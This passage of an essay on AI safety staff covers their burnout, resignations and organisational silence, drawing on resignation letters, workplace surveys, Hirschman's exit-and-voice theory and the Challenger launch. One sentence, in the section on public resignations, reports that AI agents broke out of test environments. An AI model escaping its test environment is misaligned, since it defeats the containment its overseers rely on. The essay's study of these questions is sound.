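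Red-teamers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed reported moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, or constant watchfulness for danger. In a virtual-reality experiment by Slater and colleagues, participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text, which is closer to how people usually test a chatbot.

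In a survey of 188 content moderators by Spence and colleagues, those who saw distressing material more often had more lasting distress. Pendse and colleagues write that "only 93.1%" of these moderators had moderate to severe distress. "Only" is odd for such a high share and suggests a slip, so the figure needs checking against the original survey. Pendse and colleagues also note that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, so the work does not harm everyone who does it.

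Their explanation differs from futility because the distress comes from what testers have to read and write, whatever the company does afterwards. But one person could easily have both problems. Pendse and colleagues point out that many moderators sign confidentiality agreements and that most never see what difference their work made. Red-teamers often have to keep their findings secret too. A tester with nightmares may be troubled both by the scenes he had to invent and by not knowing whether anyone fixed the model.

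A company could separate the effect of disturbing material from the effect of not hearing back by telling a randomly chosen half of its red-teamers what became of their findings. If the material is the whole problem, both halves should sleep equally badly. If the informed half became less cynical but had just as many nightmares, the cynicism and the nightmares would need separate remedies.

### The comparison with academia

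AI safety may just be another stressful profession. In an online discussion of Greenberg's survey, one commenter argued that the field had the same long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers as other ambitious workplaces. The commenter suggested that people who work on AI risk might prefer to blame their stress on the burden of protecting humanity because that explanation is flattering. To test the idea, the commenter asked a language model for comparable figures on early-career academics.

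Some results from Greenberg's survey look close to those for early-career academics. In the survey, 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving, while 51 per cent of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Among Greenberg's respondents, 29 per cent had depression or hopelessness, while a pooled estimate found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24 per cent of doctoral students. A language model chose and summarised the studies of academics, so each of their figures needs checking against the original before anyone relies on it.

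Even if the numbers are right, they measure different things. Cutting back is a smaller step than leaving, so the 45 per cent may include people who only wanted to work fewer days. Clinically significant symptoms are a stricter test than ticking "depression or hopelessness". For difficulty switching off, the model's comparison figure was the share of doctoral students who ranked work-life balance among their top five concerns. A student could rank it that highly because of evening laboratory work and still have no trouble switching off afterwards.

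Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academia is notorious for low pay, too many candidates and insecure jobs. The commenter argued that if AI safety is better funded and doesn't have these problems, but has similar rates of distress, then something about the field itself must be causing some of that distress.

A further comment challenged that reply's assumption that AI safety jobs are secure. It cited a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research-fellowship places in 2026, compared with an estimate of about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations in 2025. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships last only weeks or months and the staff estimate probably missed a lot of people. Still, it seems likely that a sizeable share of newcomers go from one temporary post to the next.

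Job insecurity probably explains more of the strain in the wider field than among permanent employees of large AI companies, who don't have to apply for a new grant every few months. Red-teamers and content moderators are an exception. Pendse and colleagues say that many of them are not formal full-time employees of the companies they work for, and may lack health benefits that cover treatment.

Postdocs and evaluators could burn out at the same rate for different reasons, such as short contracts for postdocs and ignored reports for evaluators. A better comparison would be with product engineers at the evaluators' company, who have similar pay and the same launch dates but no duty to warn anyone.

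Those engineers may be stressed too. LinkedIn's early 2023 article *The dark side of AI* quotes Yohann Abittan, a former AI product manager, describing the industry as "exciting and tiring" and everyone in it as "scared to be behind". If evaluators and engineers who worked the same hours were equally burnt out, ignored warnings would probably not be adding much to the evaluators' burnout.

### Hours, status and fear

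The most common complaint in Greenberg's survey was trouble switching off, which can affect even people who don't work long hours. One respondent wrote that because "the need in the world is effectively unlimited", no amount of work ever felt like enough. Greenberg and Rodriguez discussed no figures on hours worked, so the survey can't show whether the people with burnout worked longer than the rest.

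Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on threats to human survival. They described clients who work as hard as they can, neglect their own needs, crash, and then do it again. Long hours contribute to their burnout, but guilt and fear seem to cause the long hours, so shortening their workday might achieve little.

Competition for status could have a similar effect. Greenberg thought that people in a community that admires dedication may compete to push themselves hardest. Rodriguez said she had always explained her hard work by the good it would do, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her. An employee with this motive might find it especially painful for colleagues to see their report rejected, even if the launch itself didn't trouble them much.

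Fear of catastrophe is the hardest explanation to separate from futility. The therapists described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, and Rodriguez named the release of an impressive new model as one possible trigger. An evaluator who had warned against that model would have reason to feel both afraid and ignored. A university researcher with the same beliefs about AI who never had a chance to warn the company would have reason only to be afraid, so surveying both groups before and after a launch would give some idea of how much being ignored adds.

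The comparison would have to account for one pressure that falls mainly on the evaluator. People who worry about AI disagree over whether doing safety work at a company such as OpenAI is acceptable or makes the danger worse. The therapists told Rodriguez that such disagreements had left some clients unable to relate well to close friends. An evaluator could therefore lose friends for helping the company while executives ignore her objections to its products. If she burned out, a survey that measured only burnout would not show which of the two had caused it.

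## Why safety staff leave, and what leaving changes

In Greenberg's survey, 45 per cent of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, and many distressed hospital workers also wanted to leave. Far fewer people resign. Since 2024, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have explained their resignations in letters, essays and social media posts. These statements show the reasons people are willing to give in public, but not how many others left for the same reasons.

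### The reasons they gave

David Robinson comes closest to saying that he left OpenAI because he could not change it from inside. He spent three and a half years there, led the writing of safety reports for 12 major model releases and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He explained his departure in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". He could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but his team was so busy with current models that it had little time for anything larger. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, which relays Business Insider's reporting, adds that he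 came to think the pressure had to come from outside.

In these accounts Robinson describes a shortage of time, so his complaint combines overwork with futility. He does not say that executives ignored his reports. OpenAI had also just cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after internal tests. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered the essay by saying that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both men could be right, since a company can hold back one model while its safety staff are too busy to change how it develops the next.

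Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a single decision, Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that he rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative before resigning in July 2026. Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replied that those commitments were not binding. The fifth premise predicts that staff will object, lose and leave, as Turner did. But he wrote that he could not stay "in good conscience", so he might have resigned even if he had expected to win the next argument.

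Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, also left over a particular policy, the plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. She announced her resignation in The New York Times in February 2026. In her words, users had given the product an "archive of human candor". OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected the company to abandon those promises.

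Other people had lost trust in the leadership more generally. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer believed it would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Jan Leike resigned the following month. He had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had lost out to product launches. OpenAI had promised his team 20 per cent of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. A team that can't run its experiments may never have a finding to report, which is a different problem from having a warning ignored.

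When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, having also worked at OpenAI, he wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to The State of AI, he had told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's questions about his posts. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carried the agency's story, noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

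Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI earlier, raised a similar objection, calling the race to AGI a risky gamble (Fortune, 2025). No company can fully address this objection alone. Even an evaluator whose reports always delayed launches could agree with Coxon and Adler.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) objects that Anthropic seemed reluctant to make any decision that risked falling behind its competitors. He also credits the company with real sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next frontier model and moving many researchers into safety work. Neither Zarkesh nor Coxon, who researched how to train models, was safety staff in the sense used here, although press reports often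 list Coxon's departure alongside those of safety researchers.

Some people left because they thought they could do their work better elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly so that he could publish more freely. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, thought she could do more from outside. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that she was also unhappy with how the culture had changed after important colleagues left.

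Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, is the hardest to classify. He resigned in February 2026 with a letter that warned of a world "in peril". PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes him saying he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) narrowed this to pressure on the safety team, which makes it sound more like a report of ignored warnings than it was. He planned to study poetry and, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, did not specify why he was leaving. Pressure to set one's values aside could cause moral distress, but in the quoted passages he names no decision that he thought wrong and describes no attempt to stop one.

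None of these people blamed burnout for their departure in the statements that the press quoted, though some may have been exhausted and preferred not to say so publicly. The letters support the claim that people leave AI companies because they object to what the company is doing or think they can achieve more elsewhere. That is narrower than the fifth premise, since someone can resign on principle without being exhausted. It is unknown whether strain pushed any of these people out.

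### Why a list of resignations has no rate

To calculate how often safety staff leave because their work feels futile, a researcher would need to know how many left for that reason over a given period and how many safety staff there were at the start. AI companies publish neither number, and newspaper reports are a poor guide to how many people left for that reason.

Many people leave without a public announcement. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* gives the example of Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI who left quietly after sending colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm. Until 2024, OpenAI also required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements to keep the shares they had earned, so some of its harshest critics may have said nothing. Landymore adds that some public resignations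 are advertisements for the writer or for a new company. Those writers have a reason to exaggerate their disagreements with their former employer.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time Robinson left, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a report on his resignation, mentions the dismissals. The three count toward the safety team's total losses but should be left out of any count of people who chose to leave.

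In an interview with Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo gave one of the few figures for a safety team. He estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024. Fortune also named eight other people who had left OpenAI after Leike. Kokotajlo thought the people who left the safety team had individually given up. That is close to the fifth premise, but it is one critic's interpretation of other people's decisions, and he had left the company four months before he gave the estimate.

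AI teams also lose many people for ordinary reasons. At Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, 13 of the 42 founding staff (31 per cent) left within little more than a year. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival* attributes this largely to lucrative offers from Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Several people left just after their first year, when employees commonly receive their first shares. A 47 per cent loss is higher, but with teams this small the difference is only a handful of people.

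Company-wide figures cover more people but do not separate safety staff from other employees. SignalFire, an investment firm, tracked employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the share still at the same company two years later. The last column converts that share into a yearly departure rate, assuming people left at a steady rate.

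| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

Anthropic, the company most closely associated with safety, kept the largest share of its staff, which fits the idea that people stay where they trust the leadership. But it was also growing quickly, and its stock was becoming more valuable. The figures don't show how much each of these mattered, and they end before the departures of 2026.

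Even at a low rate of departure, a large company loses many people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's analysis of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 in September 2026. At 11 per cent a year, more than 550 people would leave annually, and Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh would be about half a per cent of them. Zarkesh wrote that "not many people leave Anthropic", which may be true as a proportion, but we could learn far more about why people leave from a few hundred former employees who said nothing in public than from three who spoke publicly.

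Other statistics look like retention figures but measure growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky put the median tenure of Anthropic's employees at about nine months. A workforce that doubled every nine months would have the same median even if nobody ever left. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Anthropic hired 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI. A company could improve that ratio by hiring faster while losing just as many people.

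### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Even if few people leave, it matters who they are. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that members of a declining organisation can respond in two main ways. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to people who might put things right, which he called voice.

When people leave an institution, the pressure for change from inside it can weaken. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to pay for a private one. They would also have pressed hardest for improvements, so the school loses its best critics just when it needs them. The parents who remain may mind the decline less, or may have nowhere else to go.

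If the argument holds for an AI company, the most worried safety staff will leave first, and the company will hear fewer objections afterwards. They will leave only if they have a better alternative. OpenAI's engineers seem to have had one, since SignalFire found them eight times more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to move to OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. Such moves may weaken protest at OpenAI but strengthen it at a competitor, so protest does not necessarily decline across the industry.

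Hirschman also argued that people sometimes complain before they leave because loyalty keeps them in place for a while, and that a credible threat to go makes managers listen. But he thought people might stay too long in organisations whose products affect everyone, because leaving doesn't free them from the effects. An evaluator who leaves OpenAI, for example, still lives in the same world as its models. The worse people in that position expect things to get, the more they feel they must stay to prevent it.

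His theory therefore predicts that the most worried employees will leave if that lets them escape the harm, and stay if it doesn't. A little evidence supports the second prediction. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, many of the most worried people have stayed. But this is one person's impression of the industry, and senior employees may also stay because they tend to have the most shares to lose.

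### When the three most worried people leave

In a hypothetical team of ten evaluators, the least worried has a 10 per cent chance of objecting in writing to a risky launch, the next a 20 per cent chance, and so on up to the most worried, who always objects. Each decides independently. A risky launch would draw 5.5 objections on average.

If the three most worried people leave, the average falls to 2.8, and the team loses 30 per cent of its staff but 49 per cent of its objections. If three people chosen at random left instead, it would lose about 30 per cent of its objections.

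How much this matters depends on how many objections it takes to make an executive reconsider.

| Objections needed | Chance that the full team raises enough | Chance after the three leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 3 | 99% | 59% |
| 5 | 78% | 7% |

Departures of safety staff hardly matter if a single objection is enough to stop a release. That should be roughly the case when a test result crosses a written threshold, although the company still needs someone competent to run the test. Where staff have to persuade an executive through the number of people who object, the same departures leave the team with almost no influence.

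Hiring new staff would not easily restore the expected number of objections to its original 5.5. Three replacements as worried as the average member of the original team would raise it to only 4.45. To get back to 5.5, the company would have to hire people as worried as those who left, and such people may be reluctant to apply.

Departures can also lead to more departures. The change in culture that troubled Campbell came after other people had left. If the seventh evaluator in the invented team had stayed mainly because the three most worried evaluators made her feel less alone, she might leave next, and the average would fall to 2.1.

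The people who remain may object more, but to make up for the whole loss, the seven would have to raise an average of 5.5 objections each instead of 2.8. After Coxon resigned, Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported some of what he had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The following month, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described leading researchers pressing for change from within their companies. Coxon's departure did not end protest at Anthropic, but Marks and Hubinger are well-known team leaders, and a junior evaluator might be less willing to contradict an employer in public.

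Hirschman's argument applies best when people leave quietly. A public resignation combines exit and voice, so the company may lose an internal critic but gain an external one.

### The case for leaving

Former employees can speak to people who would never read an internal report. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that public attention to AI risks surged in the following days.

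The effects of this attention are harder to identify. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that chief executives added to it by calling for a slowdown that same week. Coxon may have encouraged them, but AI agents had broken out of test environments in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work in response. More than 1,300 employees had also signed a letter calling for tools to slow AI development. Coxon's departure is probably the best evidence that a single resignation can have influence, but it does not show that resigning changed a release.

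Most resignations attract far less attention than his, and some attract ridicule. Sharma's letter made news in several countries, but PC Gamer mocked its vagueness and its footnotes. A specific complaint gives journalists something to check and the company something to answer. Turner's complaint was specific, and Google had to explain which uses of its AI it opposed.

Resignations can also put pressure on a company by making it harder to hire. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies fear their staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys", and that this fear is one reason public criticism works. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public. This pressure depends on the company knowing why people left, so someone who leaves quietly for a vaguely described new project adds little to it. Resigning also uses up the threat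 of resigning, so an evaluator who tells an executive that she will leave if a model launches without a safeguard may achieve more than one who resigns the day after the launch.

Some people leave to avoid taking part in something they believe is wrong. This reason does not depend on what leaving achieves. If Turner was right about Google's deal, he had a reason to go even if Google immediately replaced him and changed nothing. Leaving also relieves moral distress, at least partly, because an employee who has left no longer has to sign the model card.

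Leaving may also change what people notice. Zarkesh wrote that he didn't fully appreciate his own "motivated reasoning" until he left, even though he had been questioning the company's effect on the world. At Anthropic he had been proud of his work and surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people with the same biases. His account is a good reason to distrust an insider's judgement that staying does good. But people who have given up a well-paid job also have a motive to believe they were right to leave. Zarkesh also says he spent the next three months talking to people at other laboratories, in AI safety and in the media, whose views may have influenced his.

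### The case for staying

An insider can learn about a dangerous model months before the public does. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim writes that this access is perhaps even more tempting than money to the academics and policy experts who have joined AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI, argues that decisions made inside these companies will matter more than most people realise. Hashim worries that each critic a company hires means one fewer outside it, and that those who join may become less critical without noticing.

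Some expertise is also hard to use elsewhere. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, Leike called leaving OpenAI one of the hardest things he had ever done because the world urgently needed to learn how to control AI systems smarter than people. He could continue that research because another frontier company hired him. An evaluator who moves to a university may lose access to unreleased models and the computing power needed to test them.

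The most common argument for staying is that the replacement will be less careful. The benefit of staying is the difference between what the two people would achieve, which can be small. Suppose an evaluator files ten reports a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of changing a release, and her replacement's reports would each have a 3 per cent chance. By staying, she changes one extra release every five years on average, or one every two years if the post would otherwise be empty. Either might be well worth staying for if the releases are dangerous, but she would have to compare it with what she could do outside the company, which is even harder to estimate.

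A written rule can stay in force after the person who wrote it leaves, as long as the company keeps it. Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework, and it remained in place after he left. Someone who has finished building a testing procedure may lose less influence by leaving than someone whose influence depends on personal contacts with product managers.

Zarkesh's criticism of Anthropic also applies to employees who stay because they distrust their replacements. He argues that a company that believes it is more responsible than its competitors can justify almost any compromise that keeps it ahead, and has an incentive to think badly of those competitors. An evaluator who believes that she alone is keeping the executives from causing a disaster has a similar reason to sign one more report she dislikes, and to think badly of whoever might replace her. Her belief could be true, since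 many people on safety teams are highly skilled and hard to replace, but it would be just as convenient for her if it were false.

Money makes motives harder to judge. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that stock made up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's spending on personnel in a recent quarter, about $1.1 billion. That averages more than $200,000 per employee for three months, though amounts vary widely. People who leave usually lose the shares they have not yet earned. Kokotajlo was willing to give up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth rather than sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which is strong evidence that he meant what he said. A colleague who stayed for access rather than shares would have no comparable way to prove it.

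## Silence, routine reporting and whistleblowing among those who stay

An evaluator who stays at an AI company to keep her access to its models does little good with that access if she stops telling anyone what she finds. Under the fifth premise, strain may make people fall silent instead of leaving. Under the sixth, their work then gets worse. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of ordinary workplaces, two experiments and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and very little comes from AI companies.

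### Why employees say nothing

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) use the title term for the widespread withholding of information about possible problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the article, they connect it with the beliefs that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. An evaluator can hold one belief without the other. For example, she may be sure that nobody would punish her for a report, but also that nobody would act on it.

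Morrison and Milliken think both beliefs start with managers, who often feel threatened by criticism from below and treat agreement as a sign that the organization is healthy. Such managers seldom ask for bad news and get annoyed when they hear it. Employees then discuss what they have seen, and their conclusions can be too gloomy. If a critic misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that she was passed over because of her criticism. If managers ignore a few comments on one policy, staff may decide that they ignore all comments. Executives can also mistake employees' silence for agreement.

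For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking part-time business degrees. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a boss. Interviewees could give several reasons for staying silent, and 30 per cent of the 40 mentioned fear of a label such as "troublemaker", 27.5 per cent fear of damaging relationships, 25 per cent futility and 22.5 per cent fear of punishment.

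None of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had the job of finding dangers, as far as the paper reports, so safety staff may well be more willing than they were to speak about a test result. But safety staff may be no braver about other things. The topic the interviewees most often avoided was the competence of a colleague or boss. An evaluator could report every score correctly and never mention that another team has tested its safeguards badly.

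### Voice, silence and burnout

Someone who raises many concerns may also hold many back. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, so how often a person speaks up predicts very little about how much that person withholds.

Voice depended more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up changes something, while silence depended more on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished. According to Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, perceived impact accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in voice that the two beliefs jointly explained, and safety for 28 per cent. For silence, the shares were 11 and 85 per cent. Sherf and colleagues found the same pattern when they surveyed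 employees repeatedly over six months.

Silence was also much more closely linked to burnout than voice was. The correlation with burnout was 0.32 for silence and −0.11 for voice, so silence shared about 10 per cent of its variation with burnout, and voice about 1 per cent. According to the summary, silence accounted for 92 per cent of what the two together explained about burnout, though together they explained only a little.

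These results fit poorly with the claim that futility burns people out. A tester who thinks her reports are useless has low perceived impact, which mainly reduces voice, and voice is only weakly related to burnout. On these figures, a tester who fears her manager is at greater risk of burnout than one who only expects to be ignored.

Silence here means keeping quiet for any reason. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 studies and, where possible, separated people who kept quiet because speaking seemed useless from those who did so out of fear.

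| Dimension of burnout | Silence from futility | Silence from fear | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 0.39 | 0.38 | −0.25 |
| Cynicism | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Lack of effectiveness | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.20 |

Silence based on futility looks at least as bad as silence based on fear in this table, though the gaps between the two columns are too small to mean much. Some figures come from only a few studies, and the true correlation between futility-based silence and cynicism could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72.

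Lainidi and colleagues also rated none of the studies as good, and those rated poor showed a stronger link between silence and exhaustion (0.59) than those rated fair (0.38). About a third of the studies came from China. In Western countries the link was 0.33, which is probably the better guide to an AI company in San Francisco.

A correlation between silence and burnout can't show whether silence wears people down or worn-out people stop talking. To find out which comes first, Knoll, Hall and Weigelt (2018), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relationships Between Four Differentially Motivated Forms...*, surveyed more than 600 working adults four times and controlled for each person's silence and burnout at the previous survey.

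Burnout predicted later silence more strongly than the reverse. People who had kept quiet because speaking up seemed useless were slightly more exhausted (a standardised effect of 0.07) and slightly more cynical (0.05) at the next survey. The effects of burnout on later silence of this kind were 0.13 for exhaustion, 0.19 for cynicism and 0.23 for a reduced sense of accomplishment. The last figure means that, other things being equal, a person one standard deviation worse off on accomplishment scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on this kind of silence at the next survey.

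That is the best evidence for the second half of the fifth premise. The effects are modest, and a boss who became more dismissive between surveys could have caused both the burnout and the silence. Still, exhaustion was the weakest predictor of silence, when it should have been the strongest if tiredness were the main reason people go quiet.

### Rejected suggestions

In *Voice in the Void*, Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues (2024) tried to produce futility-based silence in an experiment. They invited university students to suggest up to ten improvements to student life on each of four topics. After each topic, one group read that the experimenters had kept its suggestions, another read that they had not, and a third was told only to move on. The messages did not depend on how good the suggestions were.

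All the students could then choose whether to comment on a fifth topic. Those whose suggestions had been turned down four times were more likely to decline. They also felt more helpless, averaging 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for the group whose suggestions the experimenters claimed to have kept. Students who heard nothing either way felt about as helpless as that second group. This suggests that four rejections made students feel more helpless than four rounds of silence did, though being ignored for years may have a different effect.

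A second experiment with 315 American shop workers had much the same result on both counts, though the effect on willingness to comment was small. Rejected students offered fewer suggestions on later topics than successful ones, but rejected shop workers kept offering as many as the other workers. Andrieu and colleagues point out that the shop workers were paid to take part and may have thought they had to fill in the boxes to be paid.

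If that explanation is right, the same thing could happen at an AI company. A salaried evaluator also has required reports to complete. Her manager could see that she filed as many as last year and miss that she no longer volunteers anything beyond them.

### How reporting could decay

An evaluator who has lost hope would probably not go from frank reports to none. The table sets out a more gradual decline.

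| Change | What it might look like | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer escalations | She files the required report but no longer takes her doubts to anyone senior | Experiments and surveys in other occupations |
| Smaller requests | She asks for a filter when she wants a delay | Interviews with AI ethics staff |
| Softer wording | "Can write a working attack" becomes "shows some relevant ability" | Older workplace studies, with inconsistent results |
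| Easier tests | She picks tests that the model is likely to pass | Conjecture |
| Reports for the file | She writes a complete report that she expects nobody to use | Conjecture |

Studies going back to the 1960s, as summarized by Milliken and colleagues, found that subordinates played down bad news when they reported to superiors, especially if they wanted a promotion or did not trust the boss. Staff at an AI company could have either motive without believing that their warnings are futile. An ambitious tester, for example, might soften a report because she thinks executives read it closely.

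Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees began making smaller requests, the only change in the table with direct evidence from AI work. This isn't obviously decay, because a reviewer who drops one hopeless demand may win three useful ones, and a manager who hears a demand for delay before every launch will soon stop listening.

Nobody seems to have followed a safety team long enough to see whether these changes happen in this order, or at all. A shift to easier tests would be especially hard to detect, because testers can usually give a good reason for choosing one test over another.

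Rules make some of this less likely, since a discouraged evaluator can't quietly skip the automated tests that OpenAI's framework requires. She has more freedom to decide what to investigate when the results leave doubt, and whether to mention a worry that no test covers.

Small amounts of softening also add up as a warning moves through a hierarchy, even if nobody does anything that looks like a cover-up. If an evaluator, her team leader and a committee each pass on 80 per cent of the serious doubts that reach them, about half reach the chief executive (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

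### The Challenger launch

At NASA, the American space agency, a warning from engineers never got from one level of management to the next. Morton Thiokol built the agency's shuttle booster rockets in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned past an inner ring. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) recounts the next five years, largely through interviews with the engineers.

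The shuttle kept flying, and gas kept getting past the rings. Thiokol eventually had a group of engineers working on the problem full time. Six months before the accident, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" and loss of life if nobody fixed the joints.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, the engineers learned that the overnight forecast in Florida was between 18 and 26°F, far colder than at any previous launch. Cold stiffens rubber, and they feared that both rings in a joint would fail, so they wanted no launch below 53°F (12°C). In a conference call with officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's executives at first backed their engineers and formally recommended waiting.

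The Marshall officials objected. NASA had already postponed the launch five times. Gas had also leaked on a 75°F day, so cold could not be the whole explanation. Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager who took part, concedes that not all the data supported the engineers, though the damage had been much worse in the cold. He recalls that NASA wanted proof that the rings would fail. He said it was "impossible to prove that it's unsafe", because the engineers could show only that the danger had grown.

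Thiokol's executives put NASA on hold. The company had an $800 million contract up for renewal that year and faced a $10 million penalty if its rockets delayed a launch. Boisjoly, Russell, their colleague Bob Ebeling and another engineer again argued against launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then polled the executives. He and two others were in favour. Bob Lund, who was in charge of engineering, hesitated, but voted to launch after Mason told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat".

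The Marshall officials told the launch team that the rockets were ready and did not mention the argument. The next morning launch control announced that it had the consensus of "the technical community". Four of the most senior people involved in the launch later said they had not known about the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

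The engineers spoke up that night. Boisjoly's memo had not grounded the shuttle, but six months later he was still arguing, despite the disappointing response. Those who stayed silent afterwards were mostly people above him. Russell, though, regrets that when Thiokol reopened the line to give its approval, he didn't tell NASA that some of the engineers disagreed. He had spoken against the launch only minutes before.

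### How damage became normal

After studying the Challenger accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in 1996 that NASA and Thiokol had gone through a "normalization of deviance". She disputed the more obvious explanation that greedy or frightened managers overruled honest engineers. At first, damage to the O-rings was a departure from what the design allowed. When the shuttle came back safely anyway, NASA and Thiokol began to study and monitor the damage while flights continued. Each safe return made it easier to approve the next flight with the same flaw.

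A run of safe flights was poor evidence that the joints were safe, however. If the risk of disaster were 4 per cent per flight (an invented figure), there would still be a 38 per cent chance of 24 flights in a row without one (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). People inside the programme could have watched 24 successes and sincerely believed the joints were good enough.

In Vaughan's account, the vote at Thiokol was the last of many decisions, and people could have made most of the earlier ones in good faith. The presidential commission also called the Challenger disaster "an accident rooted in history". Lawrence Mulloy, the Marshall official who had argued hardest for launching, told the commission that he had only been checking whether Thiokol's conclusion was sound. This explanation served his interests, but checking conclusions was also his job. Vaughan's account is less convincing for the last few hours,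 when the engineers said plainly that this launch was different and nobody told the launch team.

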